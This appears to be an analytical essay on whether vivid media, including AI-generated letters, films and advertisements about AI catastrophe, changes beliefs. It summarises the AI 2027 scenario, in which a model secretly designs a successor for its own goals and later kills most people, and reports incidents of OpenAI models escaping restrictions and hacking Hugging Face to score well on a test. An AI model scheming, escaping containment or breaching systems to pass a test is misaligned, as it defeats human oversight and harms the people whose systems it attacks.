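AI can also make text more vivid. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave American parents one of three descriptions of life in 2050. Some read a factual report, some read an AI-written letter in the voice of a stranger in 2050, and others read an AI-written letter in the voice of their own child, tailored to the child's name, age, gender and home. All three described both a future in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. The parents then rated a package of climate policies and decided whether to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

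The letters made parents feel much more empathy for people in 2050, but they did not change support for the policies. On a seven-point scale, the stranger's letter changed support by −0.01 points and the child's letter by −0.05, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude gains of more than about 0.2 points. Donations were three or four percentage points higher with the letters, a difference that chance could explain. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's.

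Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 parents who had opened both futures, as they had planned. This left 659 readers of the report but only 480 of the child's letter. If the groups started out equal in size, about four in five people stayed with the report and three in five with the child's letter. The parents who stayed with a letter were probably more patient or more interested than average, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were.

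The experiment also shows that the calculations in the table above prove little. The stranger's letter raised empathy by 0.63 points, and each point of empathy was associated with 0.52 points more policy support. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 0.33, but the measured effect was practically zero. Either the letters also did something that cancelled the gain almost exactly, or empathetic parents already supported the policies. The same doubt applies to the +0.45 attributed to fear and sadness using Bünzli and Eppler's figures.

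Powdthavee and colleagues also asked parents how likely each future was, a question that most experiments on vivid messages leave out. The letters did not make the bad future seem clearly more likely, but they lowered the judged likelihood of the good one by 0.42 points in the stranger's version and 0.30 in the child's. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. It suggests that a detailed story may make escape from a threat less believable without making the threat itself seem more likely. Still, the letters are a weak test of vividness, because parents did not find the future more vivid after reading them.

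#### Video against a long text

*Let's Get Reel* (2026), a September preprint about attitudes to foreign policy, compares an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with AI-generated pictures, and a short text. The video did no better than the plain long text at stirring people's feelings or changing their policy preferences. It did slightly worse than the text with pictures. The video and both long texts beat the short text on every measure except attentiveness.

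A campaigner who compared a film only with a short statement would therefore credit the film with an effect that a longer text could have had. Similarly, an experiment reported by MIT News in 2021 found that political videos were only modestly more persuasive than text. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) compared false claims in text, AI-generated pictures and video among 982 Americans, and found that the pictures rarely did better than the text.

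A much larger body of work supports using pictures. Mario Herberz and Tobias Brosch of the University of Geneva combined 71 studies of climate messages, with 216,000 participants in total. Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study* reports that emotional messages did significantly better than scientific evidence alone, and that pictures made messages more effective. These results are a good reason not to give up on pictures because of one set of experiments. But the emotional messages included stories and wonder at the beauty of nature, so the average is weak evidence about generated disasters in particular. Bünzli and Eppler themselves cite an experiment in which AI-generated views of car-free American cities increased support for sustainable policies, but those pictures were pleasant and gave viewers no threat to resist.

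### When AI causes the disaster

Nobody can photograph an AI takeover, so viewers who see one on a screen will know that someone made the picture, unless the film-maker fools them into thinking that the disaster is happening. In Study 3, the only picture viewers who were as willing to make sacrifices as people who read the text alone were the 148 who mistook a generated disaster for a photograph. An honest campaigner cannot expect many viewers like them. The labelled group is a better guide to how viewers of an AI takeover film might respond. They were frightened and saddened, but they trusted the sender less and were no more willing to act.

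Even that comparison is imperfect. The audience of *The Day After* also knew that the war was staged, and nobody has tested whether people resent actors and film sets as much as they resent generated pictures. Bünzli and Eppler showed still pictures once, with a line or two of text, while a film has time to give more explanation.

Reactance may be weaker in a campaign about AI. Bünzli and Eppler asked people what they would give up, and a message that leads to a petrol tax affects something the viewer does every day. Most viewers would not notice the effects of a law that limits how companies train large models, unless they expect to lose a tool they rely on. Viewers can still feel manipulated when the law burdens someone else, so the loss of trust is more likely to carry over to AI campaigns than the anger about sacrifice.

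Pictures of AI catastrophe could have a larger effect on judged risk than pictures of climate disasters. In all three of Bünzli and Eppler's experiments, people rated the risks of climate change as high whether or not they saw a picture, so the pictures had little room to raise the ratings. Hart and colleagues found that a photograph could change views about floods but not the more settled views about climate change. Many people have thought much less about AI catastrophe than about floods or climate change, so a picture might change their views more.

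A climate charity that uses AI-generated pictures may look careless about its own cause, since generating a single picture can use as much electricity as charging a phone halfway, according to a study that Bünzli and Eppler cite. A group that warns about AI with AI-generated footage might similarly look hypocritical, but it might also make its point well, because viewers would see for themselves what the technology can do. None of these experiments measured which impression viewers would form.

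## The AI 2027 scenario as film and as generated scenes

In 2025 two organisations made videos of AI 2027, a written scenario of an AI takeover. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a long film with a presenter and a professional crew. BBC World Service illustrated the story with AI-generated scenes and then interviewed a critic. AI 2027 is public and its forecasts are still being revised, so anyone can check what each video left out and how well it matches the current forecasts.

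### The written scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI models to build the next one faster, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. In 2027, OpenBrain's safety team catches the fourth model secretly designing a successor to serve its own goals. The story then splits. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on for fear of losing to China. The AI gains the government's trust and acquires an army, and in mid-2030 it kills most people with the biological weapons in the passage Pinker quotes. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain unplugs its most advanced system and uses a safer one to build AIs that do what people want, though a tiny group ends up with enormous power.

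The authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They call the result one of many possible futures, and warn in an expandable box that everything after 2026 is much less certain than what comes before. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they tried to get the most important points right, then had to fill in details they thought unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals, which are very hard to predict.

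### A presenter and a film crew

The 80,000 Hours film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, took about nine weeks to make. The makers put its cost at $50,000 plus about 450 hours of staff time, or about $160,000 in total. They had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. It had 8.9 million by December 2025, and 80,000 Hours later reported more than 10 million.

People had watched for 1.4 million hours by then, at a cost of about 11 cents per hour. The average view lasted about nine and a half minutes, or 29% of the film. The makers guess that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading their website, because viewers are less likely to be the people they want to reach and probably pay less attention. On that guess, the equivalent of one reading hour cost between 33 cents and $33.

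The makers can show that the film got attention, but they also admit that they have no good data on who watches it or whether it changes anyone's behaviour. They wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but weren't sure what, and have since said that they could have made the next steps clearer. Health researchers would recognise this problem, since fear appeals work better when people also hear about a remedy that works.

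Viewers' ratings of the film were 97% positive. Those who objected in the comments called it alarmist or too speculative, disliked its framing of the United States against China, or thought it overstated what language models can do. Some guessed that the presenter, Aric Floyd, was AI-generated because he looked too perfect, so filming a real person evidently doesn't guarantee that viewers will think he is real. People who leave comments are unlikely to be typical viewers, though, so none of this shows what most of the audience thought.

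In a detailed reply to the makers, one commenter complained that the film left out important caveats. The scenario depends heavily on its authors' judgement, so a viewer who doesn't share or trust that judgement has little reason to accept the conclusions. Critics also say the model behind the dates would have produced similar results whatever data went into it. The forecast also relies on a graph from the evaluation group METR showing how long a task AI can complete, and some researchers dispute the method behind it.

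The same person thought the film implied more agreement among experts than there is, and cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AI as capable as people. That survey predates the progress that led the scenario's authors to shorten their forecasts in 2026, so it is weaker evidence now, but the caveat about personal judgement is just as important.

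The film does include an interview with Kokotajlo and "some criticisms and counterarguments", according to 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*. The complaint is that the caveats aren't prominent enough, and the viewing figures strengthen it. The average view ends before a third of the film is over, so a caveat near the end reaches only the most patient viewers. Anything that every viewer needs to know, such as that the scenario is one guess among many, belongs in the first few minutes.

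In his critique of the film, Matt Reardon objected mainly that it didn't make an argument. Its makers think it did well partly because it tells a story, which keeps people watching. A story can move from one event to the next without giving any reason to expect the next event, and viewers may not notice.

### Generated scenes at the BBC

BBC World Service's eight-minute video *AI2027* came out on August 1, 2025. The narrator opens with an unqualified claim, "This is what the world will look like in about a decade", and only then attributes it to a group of researchers and calls their paper controversial. The narrator then explains that, as an experiment, "we've illustrated it using text-to-video AI", all within roughly the first half-minute. The description under the video repeats that the BBC recreated the scenes with "mainstream generative AI tools".

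A spoken notice at the beginning tells viewers that AI made the pictures, but anyone who watches without sound or joins at the fifth minute, when humanity dies, misses it. Knowing that AI made a picture also does not help anyone judge how likely the event in it is.

The BBC relied mostly on the sceptic Gary Marcus to address how likely the scenario is. In the film he calls it "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon". He also praises its vividness for provoking thought, and advises people to take it as a reason to wake up and ask whether regulation is adequate, not as a specific story that will come true. The BBC deserves credit for including this serious caveat.

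The chapter on Marcus and the slowdown ending come late in the film, however. By the BBC's chapter times, the story takes up the first five minutes and 39 seconds, about 70% of the film. The chapter on Marcus lasts 74 seconds, and Larsen then describes the slowdown ending in the last minute and a quarter. The narrator says near the start that the researchers predict humanity's extinction, so a viewer who stops watching after the deaths would not know that they also wrote an ending in which people survive.

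BBC World Service also had no control over how others presented its pictures. Three days after the release, Kanchwala (2025), in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, wrote about the video for an Indian newspaper. The article mentions that the video is AI-generated, but its headline presents the illustrated "experiment" as "Chilling Footage Of Exactly How It Will Happen". One headline is weak evidence of what the audience believed.

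### Does picturing an event make it seem likelier?

Neither organisation has published data on whether its film changed how likely viewers thought a takeover was. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the question since the 1970s by asking people to imagine an event and then judge how likely it is.

Carroll (1978) reports two such experiments in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning. In the other experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record. Some students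 also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

Carroll's students knew that they were imagining something hypothetical, as Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic*. That is a problem for anyone who expects an AI-origin label to protect viewers. Viewers learn from the label that the scene is invented, which the students already knew because they had invented the scene themselves.

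The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can bring it to mind. This implies that an event should seem less likely if people try to imagine it and struggle. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985). People who imagined having a disease with symptoms that were easy to picture thought they were more likely to catch it than people who had only read about it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, imagining them made the disease seem less likely.

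The result for hard-to-picture symptoms may matter more for AI, because most people would struggle to picture how software could defeat a government. A campaigner who asks an audience to imagine it may therefore leave them less worried than before. A film shows them how it might happen, so it could have a larger effect on judged probability than asking them to imagine it, especially among people who had tried and failed. Nobody has tested this with AI.

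Other evidence suggests caution about the size and even the direction of the effect. Carroll's students were judging familiar events that everyone knew could happen. The German and British audiences of *The Day After Tomorrow* thought climate change less likely after seeing the film. By contrast, in a 2010 study by Karyn Riddle that Kitzmann and Mistele describe, students who watched the most vivid violent television dramas gave higher estimates of crime and police misconduct. But crime dramas exaggerate something that does happen, whereas an AI takeover has no precedent.

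MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research published in 2021 in which imagination also made people more accurate: they judged the risk of the pandemic better after imagining its consequences alongside factual information. Epidemiologists had infection figures to provide, whereas the makers of an AI film have only expert opinions, which vary. They could at least show the full range of those opinions.

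### Detail and the conjunction fallacy

Added detail makes an event less probable, yet people often judge the detailed version more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In April 1982 they asked 245 students in British Columbia about the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown that many. The first event includes the second, so the second can't be more likely. The average estimate was 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake and 2.2% for a flood from any cause.

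The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts. Professional forecasters commit it too. At a congress in Istanbul, one group put the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union breaking off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high. The second scenario made a better story because the invasion gave the break a cause.

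The forecasters have a reasonable defence. Those who read about Poland had learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others may have overlooked. Perhaps 0.47% was the better estimate, and the other group guessed too low because they hadn't thought of that route. If so, a viewer who had never considered an AI that designs its own successor could be right to raise their estimate after seeing a film about one. Tversky and Kahneman partly agree, writing that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but that relying on them to judge probability can be "highly misleading".

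The defence does not work when the same person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. About 65% gave the higher figure to the narrower group. When other students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made the mistake, and the rate fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many men were over 55. According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that asking for counts in this way makes the mistake disappear, but some students in these groups still made it.

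At no extra cost, a narrator could ask viewers to picture a hundred ways the next ten years might go, then say how many look anything like the film. This wording has not been tested on film, and the narrator would need to say whose estimate it is.

### Six steps at 80%

The race ending needs roughly six things to happen:

1. AI becomes good enough to do AI research.
2. Its research leads quickly to superintelligence.
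3. The superintelligence has goals its makers did not intend.
4. The company sees warning signs and carries on.
5. Governments hand over real power.
6. The AI uses that power to kill people.

Suppose a viewer finds each of the six steps 80% likely, given the ones before it. The chance of all six is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. After accepting every scene, the viewer would probably leave thinking the ending likely, even though their own estimates make it unlikely. The blog post *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) shows that a person can find each step plausible without expecting the ending. It calls the scenario's basic elements "all individually plausible" but does not consider the scenario likely.

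The obvious reply is that a similar disaster could happen in other ways. Suppose the film's version, with its particular weapon and war scare, has a 1% chance, and 24 other routes are each equally likely. If no two can happen together, the chance that one of the 25 happens is 25%. A critic who rules out the film's version has then removed only one twenty-fifth of the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is hardly a sceptic about AI risk, but in his essay *Burdensome Details* he interrupts an imaginary futurist's story about an arms race to ask, "how do you know it will be China?"

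Tversky and Kahneman's work supports the reply in one respect. They warn that scenarios make an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. If an AI catastrophe is that kind of failure, a single vivid story could make its own plot seem too likely while the general danger still seems too small.

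But the reply depends on the routes being separate. In nearly all stories of AI takeover, a superintelligence pursues goals of its own. If a critic gives that step a 5% chance, the combined probability of the routes that depend on it cannot exceed 5%, however many there are. LeCun and Jordan reject shared steps of this sort, so inventing more plots does not answer them. Answering their objection requires an argument about the shared step, which is also the hardest one to film.

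### A date that moved away and came back

A film with a year in its title can go out of date in a way that a film about a general danger cannot. AI Futures Project has published its changing forecasts in unusual detail, mainly in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the quarterly updates that followed. The table shows the dates by which two of the *AI 2027* forecasters thought there was an even chance of having AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

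| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the update's authors) | The same range |

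Even in April 2025, neither of them gave 2027 a 50% chance. *AI 2027* uses that year because it was the most likely single year. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and 2029 and 2030 10% each. 2027 is then the most likely year, but it has an 80% chance of being wrong, and the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

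In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back the predicted date. The AI Futures Project complained that they had compared the year previously judged most likely with a new median (even-odds) date, and that some had implied the authors were once confident of 2027. The newspapers were right about the direction, because the medians had moved two to four years later. But a title with a year in it makes it easy to misread the scenario as a confident prediction, and both films helped make the title famous.

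Coding agents then improved faster than the forecasters expected, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the forecast dates forward by about a year and a half. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier again. The largest change came on November 10, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

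Their main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They published in a hurry and said the modelling might contain errors. Since one report changed the forecast this much, it could change again.

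Someone who saw the BBC film in August 2025 might have remembered the date 2027. For most of the following year, AI 2027's forecasters considered that date too early, and they now consider it about right for a major step. The film stayed the same throughout. *The AI 2027 Scenario* asks readers whether adding 20 years would make them feel much better, which suggests that the date was never the point. Twenty more years should probably matter somewhat to a voter, because governments would have time to prepare.

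Dates are useful because people can check them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and the August update put it at 70–90%. If a film-maker removes the dates to avoid embarrassment, viewers can't check whether events are keeping pace with the story.

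The scenario's good record so far is limited evidence for its ending, because the pace of progress bears on only the first two of the six steps. If a viewer raises those two from 80% to 95% and leaves the other four at 80%, the chance of the whole chain rises from 26% to 37%. That is a substantial rise, but most of the remaining doubt is about what a superintelligence would want and what people would let it do, and the scenario's record on computing and coding does not test either.

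### Correcting a text and correcting a film

*AI 2027* could be corrected where readers would find the changes. A note added to its introduction in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the most likely year and that the team's even-odds dates were later. The team also paid an online critic $500 for pointing out mistakes, and corrections to the model were one reason Lifland's date moved back in July 2025.

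A film is harder to correct. The owner of an online video can change its title, thumbnail and description at any time, and 80,000 Hours tested different titles and thumbnails to see which drew more viewers. But changing the narration usually means publishing a new video, which starts with no views. In July 2026, the page where 80,000 Hours introduces its film still had no note about the revised forecasts, although adding one would have taken a few minutes.

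About nine-tenths of the film's first 10 million views came before the end of 2025, before any of the 2026 revisions, so a correction in April would have missed nearly all of those viewers. Corrections to the text also miss people who read it in its first week and never went back, so text has an advantage over film only with later readers.

Generated scenes are easier to replace than filmed ones. A broadcaster can change a date or an ending by generating new pictures for a few dollars, while the makers of a presenter-led film need to bring back the presenter and perhaps rent the studio again. The BBC could have published a new version after every new forecast. But each version would have been as vivid as the last, and people who had seen two of them might reasonably have wondered why either made its events look so certain.

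## Two AI-risk advertisements of 2026

The BBC's AI 2027 video ran for eight minutes, but an advertisement usually runs for two at most. In 2026, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) each used an advertisement that short to make people think about catastrophe. Anthropic was promoting itself. MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than twenty years, wants governments to stop companies like Anthropic from building it.

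### A burning house during the World Cup

Anthropic launched its film "There's Hope in Hard Questions" in July 2026 and showed it widely during the football World Cup, including the quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes the opening, in which a house burns while members of the public ask questions about AI. One asks "Can AI be trusted?" over what looks like surveillance footage of software scanning the faces in a crowd. Another asks who will hit the brakes if we need to, and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones.

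The mood changes about halfway through, when people wonder whether AI could make them better teachers or help them connect with others. The last shot is of a person looking out to sea, according to DesignRush's *Anthropic Opens the Floor for the Public*. Creative Moment's *Anthropic asks the hard questions, but has it built your trust?* calls the film "more a collage of questions rather than answers".

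The pictures seem to be mostly photographs. STALKR's *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026), a note by the company that did the picture research, describes 90 seconds of still photography, from candid snapshots to photojournalism. STALKR found much of it and negotiated licences for a large range of images. The film is therefore not a synthetic depiction of an AI catastrophe. The people buried in the cemetery presumably died of something else, and only the question about brakes connects them with AI. Landymore takes the cut to mean that AI could kill us all, and many viewers probably did too. But nobody in the film says so or gives a reason to believe it, so viewers have nothing to check.

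In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic asks people only to send in their hardest questions about AI, and promises to report what it does about them and where it falls short. The campaign site, *There's hope in hard questions*, has recordings of people the company met around the United States. In one, Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years to find out what chronic illness she had, asks whether AI will make diagnosis quicker.

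### What is the company selling?

Anthropic says it ran the campaign because it cannot act in the public interest without understanding what the public hopes and fears. Before the launch, it surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. The fears it lists are lost jobs, devalued creative work, a weakened ability to think and connect with others, and AI in the wrong hands. It does not list an AI that nobody controls, although that is the fear the cemetery most obviously suggests.

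Critics suspect a commercial motive. Serazio, a communication professor, calls extinction warnings a sales pitch, aimed partly at investors who expect their money to buy the most powerful technology in history. The reasoning is that an AI able to wipe out civilisation must also be able to handle everyday tasks such as email. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had written that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising.

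That is true, but it makes the charge hard to test, because any warning from an AI company would fit it. Serazio's own research offers some evidence against the charge. The more than seventy AI commercials in the study promised things like efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If talk of extinction sold chatbots to the public, more companies would presumably put it in their commercials. Such talk may still appeal to investors, who want to know how large the market could become.

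A charge that fits Anthropic's film better is that it may lead viewers to think the company worries more than its rivals do. The burning house shows them almost nothing about what Claude can do. Landymore accuses the company of wearing "its most concerned face" to convince people that it is the industry's good guy. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* makes a similar criticism and expresses doubt that the public sees the company that way. The campaign site supports this reading, since it moves from the hard questions to the sentence "We build Claude so that people and organizations can answer their own" and ends with the brand's slogan, "Keep thinking".

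Critics within the AI safety field object that a company can improve its image by talking about risk while dropping the commitments that would reduce it. The best evidence for this is MIRI's campaign page *Do not accept*, which lists safety promises that AI companies have broken. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development if its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Less than five months later, it was paying to broadcast an advertisement that included a stranger's question about who would hit the brakes.

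Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause was that stopping alone made no sense while its rivals raced ahead. If that is right, the answer to the stranger's question is that no single company will hit the brakes, so it would take governments or an agreement between companies. Anthropic could have put that answer in the film, where it would have taught viewers something and been harder to dismiss as branding.

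Anthropic stands to gain from looking careful whether the risk is large or small, so its motive affects how much to trust its claims but isn't evidence about whether the danger is real. Its promise to report on its own actions is more useful than the film, because outsiders can compare the reports with what the company does.

Campaigners have a similar problem. MIRI depends on donors who share its alarm, and its fundraiser that ended in December 2025 raised just over $1.8 million of the $6 million it wanted (MIRI, 2025). Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* quotes CJ the X, who has advised MIRI on communications and thinks AI safety advocates are too close to Silicon Valley. CJ says the people warning that AI might kill everybody "use AI more than anybody I know". The public may therefore distrust these advocates as well as the companies they criticise.

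### Terms and conditions

MIRI launched the campaign "Do Not Accept" in November 2026 with the agency Don't Panic. MIRI planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York, according to a trade article cited in *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The campaign's main image is a close-up of a girl's eye with an X reflected in it. MIRI doesn't say on the campaign page whether it shot the film or generated it.

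The page imitates the terms of service that people accept without reading. It lists five things AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for, each followed by a statement that visitors don't have to accept it.

| What the public has supposedly accepted | Some of the support MIRI gives |
|---|---|
| AI systems are already escaping control | About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
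| Their makers don't understand how they work | A researcher's joke from 2020 that crediting "divine benevolence" was the best explanation on offer |
| Companies keep breaking their safety commitments | Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause |
| AI will very likely kill everyone | A 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction a global priority, signed by more than 700 researchers and public figures |
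| Nobody can stop, because someone else might build it first | A second film, about a treaty, with sources on nuclear agreements and on the few companies that advanced chipmaking depends on |

The support for the fourth item is weaker than the claim. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 2% could sincerely sign the 2023 statement, because that risk is worth a great deal of effort to prevent. The signatories include Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic and evidently don't think disaster is so likely that they should stop. "Very likely" is MIRI's own view, and a visitor who attributes it to all 700 signatories will misjudge what experts believe.

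At the bottom of the page, MIRI asks visitors to add their names to a public refusal. Signing is easy, but people also need some reason to think it will help. The material on treaties and chip factories gives them one, but only if they read that far. MIRI's page for volunteers takes a cleverer approach. It lets people pledge to march in Washington on the condition that 100,000 others pledge too, so nobody who signs has to fear marching alone.

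### Feeling bad about extinction

The most useful criticism of the MIRI film comes from rcc, who supports the campaign's aim and doesn't object to emotional appeals. In rcc's account, such an appeal normally shows something happening, makes viewers feel bad about it, and asks for an action that would prevent it. The MIRI film makes viewers feel bad about human extinction but asks them to oppose superintelligence. It says that superintelligence threatens everything we love but doesn't explain why. The emotion therefore supports only the claim that extinction is bad, which viewers already believed.

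The word "superintelligence" may be another obstacle. rcc points out that the campaign never defines it, and suspects that many people will confuse it with "Super Intelligence," President Trump's new name for AI. Viewers have to visit the website to hear the argument, and rcc doubts that many will. Most people who saw an advertisement claiming that scientists were trying to kill them would not visit a website to find out how.

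Caleb Biddulph, replying on the forum, thinks viewers can supply the missing link themselves, because many people already distrust AI companies and know from *The Terminator* how a machine might turn on its makers. Biddulph adds that the field has many introductions for people who enjoy an argument, but others respond better if the feeling comes first and the explanation later. rcc answers that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about AI's mistakes, so they see no connection between AI and *The Terminator*.

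Both could be right about different viewers. But Biddulph doesn't account for how few viewers may reach an explanation that comes later. Suppose a million people see the film in cinemas and one in a hundred visits the website, which is a generous rate because they have to remember the address until after the main feature. Then 990,000 people get the feeling without the argument. The AI-written letters from 2050, which raised parents' empathy but not their support for climate policies, suggest that a feeling may achieve little by itself.

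The full argument is too long for an advertisement. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which explains why the institute expects smarter-than-human AI to end in catastrophe, takes about 39 minutes to read. But a film needs only enough of the argument to make the connection, and another reply to rcc nearly provides that. In it, Seth Herd calls the danger quite intuitive, since companies are building something smarter than you that doesn't always do what you want. A narrator could say that in under ten seconds. It would not convince LeCun, who blames the recent incidents on badly designed tests, but it would give viewers a claim to accept or dispute.

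Herd mainly argues that almost any advertising is better than none. People use advertisements to show what they care about, so if nobody advertises a danger, it looks as though nobody takes it seriously. This is a better defence of the film than Biddulph's, because it holds even if the film explains nothing. The argument also matters for a remedy that depends on other people joining in. But an advertisement proves only that somebody paid for it. A long list of names from one's own town would be better evidence that ordinary people care, and MIRI does ask signatories where they live.

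Anthropic's film also evokes a feeling without explaining its cause, since nothing in it shows how AI would fill a cemetery. This matters less for Anthropic's purpose, because viewers can conclude that the company is thinking about the danger without understanding it themselves, whereas MIRI needs them to want superintelligence stopped.

### Reactions are not effects

Neither organisation seems to have published a test of whether its film changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour. Evidence about the reception comes mostly from social media and the trade press. Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, wrote "i thought this was satire". A viral post mocked Anthropic for answering the question of how to stop a dangerous superintelligence with half a second of gravestones. TechRadar's *I thought it was satire* describes the reactions as mixed, while STALKR reports wide acclaim and first place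 on a list of creative campaigns in *AdAge*, a trade magazine.

People post about an advertisement when they find it ridiculous or brilliant, so their posts don't reflect the reaction of the millions who watched it at half-time in a football match and felt mildly uneasy. Trade rankings reward how well an advertisement is made. LessWrong readers voted on balance to disagree with rcc's post, but they are badly placed to judge what someone new to the subject would understand from the MIRI film, because they already know the argument it leaves out.

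The signatures on MIRI's page are better evidence, since signing is at least an action, but we can't tell from them which signers the film persuaded and which already agreed. Anthropic's large surveys can't show an effect either, because the company ran them before the film came out. MIRI acknowledged in its 2024 communications strategy, when it was hoping to expand into video, that the effects of such work are hard to measure.

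Researchers could survey New York and a similar city without the posters, before and after the campaign. Suppose a third of New Yorkers notice the campaign, and support for halting superintelligence rises by six percentage points among them. Support across the whole city then rises by only two points. With 1,000 people in each of the four surveys, the margin of error on the comparison would be about six points, so the researchers would probably miss the effect. They would need nearly 10,000 people in each survey just to reduce that margin to two points.

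An experiment is much cheaper. If researchers showed the film to a random half of 2,000 volunteers, everyone in that half would see it, so the difference to detect would be the full six points, with a margin of error of a little over four. They could also show a third group the film with Herd's ten-second explanation added, which would test rcc's criticism directly. Volunteers who have agreed to watch a film will watch it more closely than commuters look at a poster, so the effect in the city would probably be smaller.

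## Message tests: real AI incidents compared with imagined catastrophe

Both advertisements tried to make viewers feel something about a disaster that has not happened. A campaigner could instead describe something an AI system has already done, or simply argue the case. If either works as well, campaigners have little reason to invent a scene. Researchers and consultants have tested all three kinds of message, mostly in words, but have seldom compared one kind with another.

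### A break-in replaces the famous names

In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages win them over. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests that the firm ran in late July and mid-August with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script started with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to catastrophe, and ended with proposals for government action.

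In July, listeners heard a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The full story of the Hugging Face incident came out before the second round. Two OpenAI models had escaped their restrictions and hacked into Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them do well on a test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

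Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger had sounded speculative in July but now seemed plausible, and the new script worked with both conservatives and liberals.

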